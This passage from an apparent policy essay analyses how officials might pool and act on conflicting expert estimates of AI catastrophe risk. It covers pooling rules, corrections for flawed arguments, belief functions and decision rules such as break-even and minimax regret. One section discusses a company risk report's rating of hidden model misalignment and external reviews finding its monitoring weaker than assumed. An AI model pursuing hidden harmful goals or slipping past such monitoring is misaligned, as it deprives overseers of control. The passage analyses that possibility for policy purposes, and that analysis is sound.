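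Extremising is meant to correct this. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) relates the need for it to how much information the forecasters share. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) shows that a weighted average of differing forecasts is never the best possible use of the forecasters' information. Practical support comes from *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014), which used forecasts from more than 1,300 experts, and from Neyman, who reports that doubling the combined evidence gave good results on real data.

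For AI risk, however, it isn't clear in which direction to extremise. Pushing a probability away from 50% makes sense if the forecasters started at 50% and learned their way down. With a power of 2, that assumption turns 0.12% and 20% into 0.03%, lower than either group believes. More generally, as Neyman explains, the push should be away from whatever probability the forecasters started with. If o₀ stands for the starting odds, and the two groups' evidence is entirely separate, the pooled odds are

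o₁ × o₂ / o₀.

With a starting probability of 1%, the calculation gives 2.9%, almost a hundred times the result for a starting probability of 50%. The concerned group's 20% now counts as strong evidence of danger because it is far above 1%. But the forecasters disagreed about the starting probability more than about almost anything else, so officials have no agreed figure to use.

The two groups also shared most of their evidence, having spent eight weeks reading and discussing the same arguments. Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling for experts who have read the same articles and reached different conclusions, and Dietrich and List defend it on similar grounds. Extremising would count the shared evidence more than once, and would do the same with new evidence as it arrived. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) explains that logarithmic pooling is externally Bayesian when the weights add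 up to 1. Squaring the pooled odds doubles the weights, so they add up to 2. If everyone then learns of a finding with a likelihood ratio of 5 before the pooling, the pooled odds rise by a factor of 25 instead of 5. Officials who pool estimates of AI catastrophe shouldn't extremise them.

Double counting is a risk even without extremising, because studies of AI risk often draw on the same people and sources. All 11 sceptics in the 2023 study had taken part in the 2022 tournament, so an analyst who lists the tournament's superforecasters and the 2023 sceptics as separate sources counts some people twice. If a list contains 0.12% and 20%, and the 0.12% is then entered a second time, the arithmetic mean falls from 10.06% to 6.7%. The geometric mean of the odds, converted back to a probability, falls from 1.70% to 0.71%.

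The analyst should group estimates that share people, data or published inputs, then pool the estimates within each group and give each group one weight. A model built on well-known people's public statements belongs in the same group as those statements. The four AI systems whose forecasts the Forecasting Research Institute publishes should count as at most one source.

### Allowing for a mistaken argument

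Pooling rules take each estimate at face value, although the argument behind it may be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, observe that a risk calculation gives the probability of disaster only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A is the argument being sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

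Their example is a report that puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is seriously flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. Multiplying these gives a risk of one in a million from that possibility alone, so the overall risk is about a thousand times what the report calculated. If the catastrophe happened, a flaw in the report would be a far better explanation than extraordinarily bad luck.

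A one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw is optimistic even for good science. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received the scrutiny that top journals do, and many flawed papers are never retracted. In 1954, American weapons designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons from the Castle Bravo nuclear test and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. A particle collider in New York ran for five years relying on a safety analysis with a significant gap that its reviewers had missed. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the point to courts. It quotes a physicist who spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would create a disastrous black hole. A judge who can't check the physics can still ask how often arguments of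 that kind turn out to be wrong, which is certainly more than once in 10⁴⁰.

Arguments about AI are much less reliable than arguments in particle physics. The lowest estimate among the reviewers of Carlsmith's report was David Thorstad's 0.00002%, or one in five million. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that the reasoning behind such a figure is badly wrong, and a 1% chance of catastrophe in that case. Then

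P(X) = 0.00002% × 0.9 + 1% × 0.1 ≈ 0.1%,

which is 5,000 times the original estimate. If the official's two figures were 1% and 0.1%, the result would be 0.001%, or 50 times the original. The answer now comes almost entirely from the official's guesses. Thorstad's figure has dropped out, and it would have made no difference if he had said one in five billion.

Some people object that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that not dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two possibilities cancel out. AI is different because people have described specific ways it could cause a catastrophe, and the sceptics in the 2023 study accepted that at least some of them could happen.

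The same doubt pulls high estimates down, as Ord and colleagues acknowledge. Nate Soares gave a figure of 77%. If his argument has a 50% chance of being sound, and the risk is 5% if it isn't, the overall probability is

0.77 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.41, or 41%.

That correction is far larger than the one to Thorstad's estimate in percentage points, but far smaller as a ratio. Allowing for a flawed argument can make a tiny estimate thousands of times larger, but it can't push a high estimate below that estimate multiplied by the chance that its argument is sound, which is 38.5% here. For estimates in the middle, Ord and colleagues expect the correction to be negligible, perhaps turning 10% into 10.001%, but that holds only when the chance of a flaw is tiny. If the concerned group's argument has a 30% chance of failing, and the risk is 1% if it does, their 20% becomes about 14%.

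The formula is a weighted arithmetic mean, with the chance that the argument is sound as one weight. An official might mostly trust the sceptics but see a 5% chance that they are badly wrong, in which case she would accept the concerned group's 20%. Her combined estimate would be 1.1%, the same as in the pooling example. So if people dislike the arithmetic mean because a small weight on a high estimate has a large effect, they have to explain why they are more than 95% sure of the low one. Some may be able to, since P(X|not A) needn't be close to 20%. The sceptics could say that if their reasoning about AI failed, they would rely instead on how rarely species as widespread and adaptable as humans die out.

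A low estimate is more credible when independent arguments support it. The physicists who assessed the Large Hadron Collider gave three arguments for its safety. They argued that black holes would decay, and that any that didn't would be unable to shed their electric charge, which they would need to do to be dangerous. They also argued that black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still observe. If two independent arguments for a low AI risk each have a 10% chance of failing, both fail only 1% of the time. If the chance of catastrophe is 1% when the arguments fail, the possibility of error adds 0.01% to the estimated risk, compared with 0.1% for a single argument. This calculation wouldn't apply to "governments would step in" and "companies would notice the danger", which aren't independent because both depend on the danger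 being visible in time.

### Evidence that pooling improves accuracy

Pooling forecasts clearly helps on questions that people can check. The Forecasting Research Institute reviewed the 38 resolved questions from the 2022 tournament and found that the median forecasts were more accurate than individuals' forecasts by roughly one standard deviation, over five times the gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants. There was also weak evidence that the medians beat a forecast of no change, which the individual forecasters had failed to do, but the medians didn't beat a simple extrapolation of the trend.

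A median, like any average, can't remove an error that most forecasters share. The median superforecaster and the median expert both gave AI less than a 10% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, so any average of the two would also have been far too low. If most forecasters misjudge the risk of AI catastrophe in the same way, pooling their estimates will preserve the error and make it look like a consensus.

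The tournament result also doesn't show that an official should use the median for AI catastrophe. The institute compared medians with individual forecasters, and most of its questions were about events within three years. Readers of *Average probabilities, not log odds* report that on Metaculus, both the median and the average of log odds consistently do better than the average of probabilities on single yes-or-no questions. That is a reason to prefer them for ordinary forecasting, but the rules differ most when estimates are both very low and far apart. Most forecasts on such a site are neither as low as 0.12% nor as far apart as 0.12% and 20%.

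Testing the rules under those conditions would take many unlikely events. If a catastrophe doesn't happen, a forecast of 1.70% gets a Brier score of 0.0003 and one of 10.06% gets 0.0101, so the lower forecast scores slightly better nearly every time, whether or not it is right. When a catastrophe does happen, the scores are 0.97 and 0.81, and the higher forecast's advantage in that one case offsets its disadvantage in about sixteen of the others. Organisers could collect several hundred questions about rare but checkable events, such as bank failures, coups and industrial accidents, and choose those on which two groups of informed people differ a hundredfold. The results would at least show whether the truth in such disputes tends to be nearer 2% or 10%.

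## Deciding whether to use a single probability at all

Pooling estimates makes sense only if they carry some information about the risk. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor think these estimates carry almost none. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they accept that forecasting extinction can be a reasonable academic activity, but they object to governments relying on the results, because a government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification. For example, a government that stops companies from openly releasing AI models should be able to explain why to the people who would have benefited, and it can't do that by citing a forecaster's unexplained estimate of 5%.

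### The case against the numbers

Forecasters could defend a probability by pointing to similar past cases. Car insurers do this, and their estimates are accurate enough for their purposes even though they might vary by 20% depending on which drivers count as similar. For AI extinction, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps estimate whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

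An accepted theory could make up for the lack of past cases, as it does for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones that nobody has seen. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide. The risk from AI depends on technological progress and on how people govern it, and no theory predicts either. Some researchers assume that human-level AI needs about as much computation as a human brain, but even if they are right, we can't infer from this whether people would keep control of such AI.

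That leaves personal judgement. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* explains that subjective probability theory requires only that a person's degrees of belief be consistent with one another, so it can't rule out very low or very high estimates. Estimates also vary widely within groups. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.25% or less, and another quarter put it at 12% or more.

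Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record can't show whose judgement to trust, and they use a thought experiment about rare events. Two forecasters know the true probability of everything, but the second never gives an answer below 1%, and so exaggerates one-in-a-million risks ten-thousandfold. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would get the better Brier score. With the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, it would still take about a hundred million.

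These figures make the problem look harder than it is, because the two forecasters answer different questions and few of the questions concern rare events. Organisers could instead ask both about the same 300 very unlikely events. If each event really had a 1% chance and they were independent, the chance that none would happen is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05, or 5%.

A forecaster who said 1% every time would look too pessimistic if none of the events happened. But adding more questions wouldn't resolve Narayanan and Kapoor's other objection. Being good at forecasting elections doesn't make someone credible about alien landings, and they think AI extinction is just as unlike anything forecasters have been tested on.

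They also suspect that the published estimates are too high. Someone who gives 0% to an event that then happens gets an infinitely bad logarithmic score, so they think an uncertain forecaster is rational to answer near the top of their range. This argument is weaker because, as they say in a footnote, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the mean. Someone who thinks a risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1% should answer 0.505%, which is much closer in ratio to 1% but is also the correct probability given their beliefs.

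Shendruk (2026) makes a similar case in *Stop trusting the extinction math* and would rather people looked at harm that AI is already doing. She points to the AI Incident Database, which lists more than 1,600 incidents. Such records are a much better basis for rules on fraud or self-driving cars than anybody's p(doom), but they can't replace an estimate of extinction risk. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that extrapolating from deaths AI has caused would probably give a very low risk of extinction, but it would describe today's technology rather than the systems people are worried about.

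Narayanan and Kapoor would let forecasts inform policy when the forecasts concern clearly defined, meaningful milestones, such as effects on jobs. But they warn that a precise definition can make a forecast nearly useless. When they wrote, the Metaculus forecast was a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. They agreed with it, but only because the question defined "intelligence" as performance on graduate exams in three subjects.

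### What happens without a number

The usual reply is that a government which refuses to estimate a risk still acts on an implicit estimate. Suppose a measure would cost $1 billion and halve the risk of a disaster costing $1 trillion. A government that rejects the measure as not worth the money is acting as if the risk is below 0.2%, since halving a 0.2% risk would be worth $1 billion. Officials may never have discussed that figure or given anyone a chance to challenge it.

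This reply works only if the government is weighing the measure's benefits against its drawbacks. If it rejects the measure because it thinks the state has no right to impose it, which it might, its decision implies no probability. Narayanan and Kapoor take roughly this view. They say the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom, so they examine only reasons why estimates might be too high. But people exposed to a risk they never agreed to can also demand a justification. How to divide the burden of proof between them and the companies is a political question, and no answer to it shows that the risk is low.

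A reader of their essay noticed that they apply their doubts unevenly. They say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, but that is also a claim about probability with no reference class. The reader accepted their advice to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but asked why the policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high.

Ezra Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, who commented on a draft of the essay, defends numbers for a different reason. He argues that stating them exposes disagreements that words would conceal. Narayanan and Kapoor tell a story that is a good example, although they use it to show that people interpret the same number very differently. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts by calling herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%.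 If she had only called herself an optimist, her listeners wouldn't have known that she put the risk that high.

Another reader raised the more serious problem that a single p(doom) doesn't separate the risk from the effect of efforts to reduce it. Astronomers can calculate the risk from an asteroid assuming nobody tries to deflect it, then work out how much a deflection mission would help. AI has no such baseline, because the companies building the systems also try to make them controllable, since customers want products that do as they're told. A forecast of 5% therefore already includes some unknown amount of safety work. Conditional forecasts partly solve this problem.

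One careful outsider, the mathematician Timothy Gowers, agreed to advise a new Mathematical AI Safety Institute because he didn't know how worried to be, and then started reading. He sorts the arguments into layers, with the objections people raise when they first hear about the danger at the bottom, the standard replies above them, and so on. He decided that until recently all his own objections had come from the bottom layer. In January 2025, for instance, his main argument was that AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill everyone.

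Gowers says he is far too uncertain to persuade anybody of a particular position, but he thinks it worth trying to cut the risk by a tenth of a percentage point. Officials can likewise try to reduce the risk while uncertain about its size. They can also use his layers to test advisers, since an adviser who can't give the best reply to their own argument probably hasn't read enough. The test won't identify who is right. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, each side knew the other's main arguments and the two still disagreed.

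Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a single probability can't justify an expensive restriction to the people who would pay for it. But officials should still ask forecasters for a probability, the reasons behind it, and how much they think they don't know.

### Asking about evidence and ignorance separately

Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes that policymakers continue to ask how probable a catastrophe is, but also ask how strong the evidence is that it will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

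Lohn writes the answers as three numbers that add up to 1, for certainty of catastrophe (C), certainty of no catastrophe (N) and ignorance (I). Then

Belief = C

Plausibility = C + I = 1 − N

probability = C / (C + N).

His courtroom example shows why ignorance needs its own number. A witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. The jury can have 80% Belief in his guilt, but that doesn't give it 20% Belief in his innocence. If the witness is unreliable, the jury learns nothing from her testimony either way, so the other 20% is ignorance.

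At the start of the 2023 study, the concerned group's probability of existential catastrophe was 250 times the sceptics'. Lohn shows that the two groups could nevertheless have had the same Belief:

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty of catastrophe (Belief) | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | 0.4995 | 0.0015 |
| Ignorance | 0.5 | 0.998 |
| Probability | 0.1% | 25% |
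| Plausibility | 50.05% | 99.85% |

On these figures, both groups consider the evidence for catastrophe very weak, but they disagree about the evidence against it. The sceptics think they have a good deal of it, while the concerned group thinks hardly anyone knows anything.

The three numbers also let a policymaker see how easily an estimate might change, which the percentages alone don't. Suppose a study provides new evidence against catastrophe, and both groups move 0.048 from ignorance to N. The concerned group's probability drops from 25% to 1% (0.0005 / 0.05), while the sceptics' drops only from 0.10% to 0.09%.

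Lohn made up these figures to show what is possible, and the real groups probably had different Beliefs. The concerned participants thought the history of other species supported their view, and their estimate fell only from 25% to 20% after eight weeks of argument. If it had rested on as little evidence as the table suggests, it should have moved much further in either direction. But nobody asked them Lohn's questions, so nobody knows how much of the 25% came from evidence and how much from ignorance.

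### Combining two experts' evidence

Lohn also shows how to combine the answers of experts who have separate evidence. In his example, one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain. The combined result depends mainly on what the experts mean by the remaining 85% and 80%.

If they mean ignorance, neither has any evidence against catastrophe. The combined Belief is the chance that at least one of them has good evidence for it:

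1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.32, or 32%.

Plausibility is 100%, because nothing counts against a catastrophe.

If they mean certainty that there will be no catastrophe, they partly contradict each other. Lohn multiplies each expert's figures by the other's:

- Both support catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03
- Both oppose it: 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68
- They conflict: 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.29

Two standard rules treat the conflict differently. Yager's rule counts it as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 3% + 29% = 32%. Dempster's rule discards it and rescales the rest, so Belief and Plausibility are both 0.03 / 0.71, or 4.2%.

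When neither expert admits any ignorance, Dempster's rule multiplies their odds. Estimates of 15% and 20% are odds of 3 to 17 and 1 to 4, so the combined odds are 3 to 68, or 4.2%. This seems absurd, but Bayes' rule gives the same result for two people who started at 50% and then found separate evidence against catastrophe. One found enough to go down to 15% and the other enough to go down to 20%, so anyone who has both sets of evidence should go lower still. Lohn says in a footnote that ignorance effectively acts as a starting probability of 50%.

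Few people would start at 50% for a catastrophe that has never happened, and if the two experts had started at 1%, Bayes' rule would give 81%. Dempster's rule also gives stranger results as more people agree. Five experts who each say 20% and admit no ignorance would produce a combined estimate of 0.1%. It would be a serious mistake to use the rule on ordinary survey answers, since respondents don't say what they started from and have mostly read the same things. (For experts with shared evidence, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling instead.)

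An analyst can also discount both experts. If the analyst considers them only 30% reliable, their figures for and against catastrophe shrink to 30% of what they were, and the rest becomes ignorance. The two rules then nearly agree:

| What the experts' remaining certainty means | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| No catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
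| No catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| No catastrophe, but the experts are 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| No catastrophe, but the experts are 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |

The same two experts can therefore produce a Belief anywhere from 3% to 32%. Lohn calls it an important shortcoming that the techniques "can lead to strange and varied outcomes". The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh devised the most famous example. One doctor is 99% certain that a patient has meningitis and assigns 1% to a brain tumour. Another is 99% certain of concussion and also assigns 1% to a tumour. Combining their opinions with Dempster's rule gives 100% certainty of a tumour, because it is the only diagnosis both doctors consider possible.

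Lohn also concedes that experts who can't give a reliable probability of catastrophe may be no better at judging the strength of the evidence. They may even be worse at judging evidence than at estimating probabilities, because analysts have had much more practice with probabilities. He replies that the aim is mainly to think and communicate more clearly about risk. That aim is a good reason to ask his two questions, but it gives little reason to put the answers into a formula.

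Plausibility also needs careful presentation. Lohn expects that high ignorance may produce "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" and lead to more aggressive policy. But almost any danger that nobody has studied has a Plausibility near 100%. A headline reporting that experts find AI extinction "99.85% plausible" would be accurate under the definition but would mislead nearly everyone who read it. An official could avoid this by writing that experts have little evidence either way on whether AI will cause human extinction.

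### Using a set of probabilities

Another approach is to keep several probabilities without choosing among them, which philosophers and statisticians call imprecise probability. An official might take seriously every estimate from the sceptics' final 0.12% to the concerned group's 20%, without saying that any is more likely to be right. The lowest and highest estimates are called the lower and upper probabilities.

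The official can then rely on any conclusion that every group's estimates support. In the 2022 tournament, for example, superforecasters and AI experts both thought AI catastrophe was at least four times as likely as AI extinction, so an official who can't choose between the two groups can still accept that conclusion. This works only if the official keeps each group's estimates for the two events together, rather than recording only the range of estimates for each event.

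New evidence changes every probability in the set by Bayes' rule. If a finding is five times as likely when the danger isn't real as when it is, the range from 0.12% to 20% becomes 0.02% to 4.8%, but the highest odds are still about 208 times the lowest. Evidence that everybody interprets in the same way can raise or lower the whole set, but it can't narrow that ratio. To narrow it, the official has to drop some of the probabilities, such as those held by people who keep making bad predictions about related events.

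The official also has to decide which estimates belong in the set. The estimates from Carlsmith's reviewers ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%. Including all of them would be fair to everyone but would rule out little. If the set contained every probability between 0% and 100%, no finding could narrow it. It seems reasonable to include an estimate if someone informed can defend it against the best objections, and to publish the reasons for leaving others out. This also takes judgement, but less than giving each estimate an exact weight.

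Belief and Plausibility are sometimes the ends of such a set, but Lohn warns against assuming so when experts conflict. In his example, Yager's rule gives 3% and 32%, which lie on either side of the experts' 15% and 20%, but Dempster's rule gives a single figure of 4.2%, which is below both of the experts' figures. Officials who want the range of defensible estimates should take it from the experts' own answers.

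An official can't use a set of probabilities alone to decide on a measure that is worthwhile at 20% but not at 0.12%. But the official can often still find a sensible choice by using a decision rule that doesn't need a single probability.

### Confidence in words

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) also has to summarise what many scientists think about an uncertain future. Its 2010 guidance for authors separates how likely something is from how confident the authors are in the finding. Confidence runs from "very low" to "very high" and depends on how good the evidence is and how far experts agree. Likelihood has its own vocabulary:

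| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The guidance generally reserves likelihood terms for findings in which authors have high confidence. For AI extinction, the evidence is limited and experts disagree strongly, so an author following these rules would probably report low confidence and give no likelihood. That would be an honest summary, but ministers could easily mistake "low confidence that AI will cause extinction" for the reassuring claim that there is "a low probability that AI will cause extinction".

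The likelihood scale also works badly for rare disasters. If each estimate gets the narrowest term that fits, the superforecasters' 0.38% is "exceptionally unlikely", the AI experts' 3% is "very unlikely" and the concerned group's 20% is "unlikely". These terms make the three estimates sound closer than they are. "Exceptionally unlikely" also covers both 0.9% and one in a million, although the first implies 9,000 times as many expected deaths. A scale for AI risk would need several more terms below 1%, but it would be better to give the numbers themselves.

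The International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026 by a large group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, mostly expresses uncertainty in prose. It describes what the evidence supports, where evidence is missing and where experts disagree. It reports that experts differ widely on how likely loss of control over AI is, but doesn't settle on a probability. It treats a slowdown, steady progress and a sharp acceleration before 2030 as plausible. This approach suits a document that has to represent so many views, and it avoids false precision. But a minister can't tell from "experts differ" whether they are arguing about 1% and 2% or about 0.1% and 20%. Printing the range of published estimates, with a confidence rating beside it, would show the size of the disagreement without committing the report to any one figure.

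### What a rating of "low" leaves out

AI companies also rate risks in words. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic judges it "very unlikely" that its models have "unknown severe pervasive misalignment", a hidden and general tendency to pursue harmful goals. If they did, it thinks people would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. A minister who hears only those words might take them to mean 5% and 60%, which leaves a 2% chance that the tendency exists and people fail to prevent a catastrophe. Another might take them to mean 1% and 70%, which leaves 0.3%. Both readings are reasonable, but the first implies almost seven times as much risk.

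Anthropic rated the overall catastrophic risk from misalignment as "low". Three METR staff members assessed that rating in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), and agreed with it as their best guess. They agreed mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or its success in training the models to behave well. They called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

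To see why the reason matters, suppose the risk is the chance that a model can cause a catastrophe, times the chance that it would try, times the chance that safeguards fail.

| | Capable | Would try | Safeguards fail | Risk | Risk if the next model is certainly capable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 1% | 20% | 50% | 0.1% | 10% |
| Company B | 50% | 2% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

Both companies could truthfully report a low risk today, but when the next model arrives, the risk rises a hundredfold at company A and only doubles at company B. METR's review suggests that Anthropic's position in the summer of 2026 was closer to company A's. Reporting "0.1%" instead of "low" still wouldn't have shown how much the risk could rise with the next model.

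Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight" and worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's document. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, although it removed nothing and the reviewers didn't change any conclusions. Still, the internal version included examples missing from the public one, and these led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have assumed.

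In November METR published a second review, this time with much more access to private data. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the risk that AI might dangerously speed up AI research. It again agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An official who receives a rating of "low" should therefore ask how close the models are to the company's thresholds, and whether the rating would still hold if the next model were considerably more capable.

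## Choosing measures when the estimates still conflict

Officials can sometimes choose a measure without deciding which estimate of the risk is right. They can do this when the measure's benefits outweigh its drawbacks at every probability that informed people defend.

### The break-even test

US agencies generally have to put numbers on a regulation's costs and benefits and show that the benefits justify the costs. When an agency can't quantify a benefit, Sunstein (2014), in *The Limits of Quantification*, recommends turning the calculation round and asking how large the benefit would have to be. For AI catastrophe, the main unknown is the probability. The official therefore looks for the break-even probability, the level of risk at which a measure's expected benefit equals its cost:

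break-even probability = C / (r × L),

where C is the cost of the measure, r is the share of the risk it removes, and L is the loss if the catastrophe happens. To compare two measures, the official uses the difference between their costs and the difference between the shares they remove.

Suppose a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units, a light measure costs 2 units and cuts the risk by a quarter, and a strict measure costs 40 units and cuts it by three quarters. The light measure is better than doing nothing if the risk is above 2 / (0.25 × 1,000), or 0.8%. The strict measure is better than the light one if the risk is above 38 / (0.5 × 1,000), or 7.6%.

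The table gives the expected total cost, which is the price of the measure plus the expected remaining loss. It uses the 2023 adversarial collaboration's final estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe and the two averages of those estimates.

| Probability of catastrophe | No measure | Light | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12% (sceptics) | 1.2 | 2.9 | 40.3 |
| 1.70% (geometric mean of odds) | 17.0 | 14.8 | 44.3 |
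| 10.06% (arithmetic mean) | 100.6 | 77.5 | 65.2 |
| 20% (concerned group) | 200 | 152 | 90 |

An official who pools the estimates by the geometric mean of odds would choose the light measure, and one who uses the arithmetic mean would choose the strict one. A minister who receives only the pooled number wouldn't know that the policy depended on which formula an analyst chose.

Break-even analysis is most useful when an agency can put an upper or lower limit on the unknown quantity, as Sunstein wrote in *Nonquantifiable* (2013). The 2022 tournament's median estimates of AI catastrophe, 2.13% among superforecasters and 12% among AI experts, are both above the light measure's break-even point of 0.8%, so an official who trusts either group should prefer that measure to doing nothing. The strict measure's break-even point of 7.6% falls between the two estimates, so whether it is justified depends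 on which group the official trusts.

*Uneasy Case for Breakeven Analysis*, a reply to Sunstein, reports that where no such limits exist, he suggests comparing the unknown benefit with one that agencies already price, such as the value of a statistical life. This comparison is less helpful for a danger that might kill everyone. People can reasonably think that extinction is worse than eight billion separate deaths because it also prevents future generations from existing, so multiplying the value of one life by eight billion may understate the harm.

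The test also relies on numbers that may be as uncertain as the probability. If the catastrophe cost 10,000 units instead of 1,000, the two break-even probabilities would fall to 0.08% and 0.76%. Both pooled estimates would then favour the strict measure, and the light one would be worthwhile even at the sceptics' estimate of 0.12%. If the catastrophe still cost 1,000 units but the strict measure removed only half of the risk, it would beat the light one only at probabilities above 15.2%. An official should therefore repeat the test with the high and low values of every disputed input.

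### Minimax regret

When the estimates fall on both sides of the break-even probability, an official can use a decision rule that doesn't require weighting them. The minimax-regret rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is the difference between an option's result and the best result available in the same circumstances. If the true risk is 0.12%, doing nothing is best, and the strict measure has a regret of 39.1 units. If it is 20%, the strict measure is best, and the light one has a regret of 62 units.

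| | Regret at 0.12% | Regret at 20% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No measure | 0 | 110 | 110 |
| Light | 1.7 | 62 | 62 |
| Strict | 39.1 | 0 | 39.1 |

The rule therefore selects the strict measure. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) warns against confusing this rule with maximin, which considers only the worst outcome of each option. In this example, maximin amounts to believing the concerned group, because every option does worst at that group's estimate of 20%. It would favour the strict measure over the light one at any price below 102 units. Minimax regret would stop favouring the strict measure if its price rose from 40 units to 52, because imposing it needlessly would then cost more than failing to impose it when it was needed.

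The choice also depends on which estimates the official includes. If the lowest is 0.12%, the official would choose the strict measure only if the highest is above about 15.4%. If the range is the tournament's 2.13% to 12%, the largest regrets are 50 for doing nothing, 22 for the light measure and 27.4 for the strict one, so the official would choose the light measure. The lowest estimate matters much less. Replacing 0.12% with 0.00002%, the lowest estimate from Carlsmith's reviewers, raises the strict measure's largest regret only from 39.1 to 40.

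Minimax regret gives heavy weight to the most extreme estimates, although it appears to avoid weighting the two camps. When policymakers choose between two measures and only the probability is in dispute, it selects the one with the lower expected cost at the midpoint of the range, which here is the arithmetic mean of 10.06%. With a third option, the match is only approximate. One mistaken high estimate can dominate the arithmetic mean, and the same objection applies to minimax regret. The problem is worse in a large group because the rule doesn't account for how many people hold each view. A hundred sceptics and one person at 20% would produce the same choice as an even split.

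The set of estimates therefore has to be credible. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* says that research should provide at least part of the basis for that credibility by combining plausible theory with data. Climate policy has several dozen modelling groups and no agreed way to rank their models, so Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio used minimax regret in 2021 to choose a policy without first picking a best model. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applies the rule to 100 published model structures, averaging over uncertain values within each structure and using minimax regret only between structures.

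Officials could do the same for AI, averaging the estimates of people who share a general view of how AI will develop and applying minimax regret across the camps. That would stop a single extreme respondent from deciding the policy. But the climate models have to reproduce measured temperatures, and no camp in the AI dispute has passed a comparable test on catastrophe.

Applying each measure to part of the problem can also reduce regret, provided the parts rarely affect one another. Doctors who don't know which of two treatments is better can give each to some of their patients, so that not everyone gets the worse one. This works because one patient's treatment rarely affects another patient. If a government could divide AI risk in the same way, applying the strict measure to 61% of the problem and the light one to the rest would reduce the largest regret from 39.1 to about 24.4. But if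 it applied strict rules to only three of five AI companies, either of the other two could still cause the catastrophe.

### How much money to spend

Governments also have to decide how much to spend on reducing the risk. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is therefore worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) builds an economic model from this observation. Jones also points to Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of its GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%, although he doesn't think anyone showed that 4% was the right amount.

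In the model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing a one-off risk of extinction that arrives at the end of a period. If they spend x, the remaining risk is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx).

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the largest share of that risk that spending could remove, and α measures how effective the spending is. Each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before. People should keep spending until another dollar would be worth as much to them in consumption as in added safety.

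In his baseline, Jones assumes a 1% risk over the next ten years. He assumes that spending could remove at most half of this risk, and that spending equal to one year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. He values a person's remaining life at 180 years of consumption and gives no weight to future generations. The table shows how the best level of spending changes when he varies one assumption at a time.

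| Assumption | Best annual spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
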